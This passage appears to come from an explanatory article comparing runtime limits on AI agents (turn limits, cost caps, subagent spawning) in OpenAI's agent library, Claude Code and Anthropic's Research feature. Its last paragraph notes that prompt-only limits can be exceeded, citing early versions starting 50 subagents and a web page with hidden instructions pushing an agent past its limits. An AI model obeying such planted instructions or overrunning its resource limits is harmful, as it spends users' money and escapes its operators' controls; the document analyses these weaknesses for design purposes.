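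The first two products are libraries for building agents. In OpenAI's, a turn is one call to the model plus all the tool calls the model then requests, so a limit of 10 turns can allow more than 10 tool calls. Developers can also offer one agent to another as a tool, and the inner agent then gets its own turn limit each time it is called. If both limits are 10 and the outer agent calls the inner one once per turn, the two can take 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 turns in total, and Liu's loops have the same weakness.

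A maximum cost also limits long answers and expensive models. But a run may end somewhat over its limit, as in Ye and Tan's trial, because the exact price of a model call is available only after the call. The limit also applies only to spending that the runtime counts, so it misses any charge a tool makes to the user's account with another company.

Claude Code, a programming agent, can start *subagents* to work on parts of a task. The runtime doesn't give subagents the tool for starting others, so calls between agents are at most one level deep. The main agent can still start many subagents one after another.

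In Anthropic's Research feature, as described in June 2025, the limits on subagents and tool calls are only instructions to the model. A lead agent sends out subagents to search the web. Its instructions suggest one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Anthropic wrote these guidelines because early versions had started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Unlike a fixed cap, the guidelines let the model match its effort to the question. But a model that misjudges a question, or reads a web page with hidden instructions, may still start 50 subagents unless the runtime blocks them.
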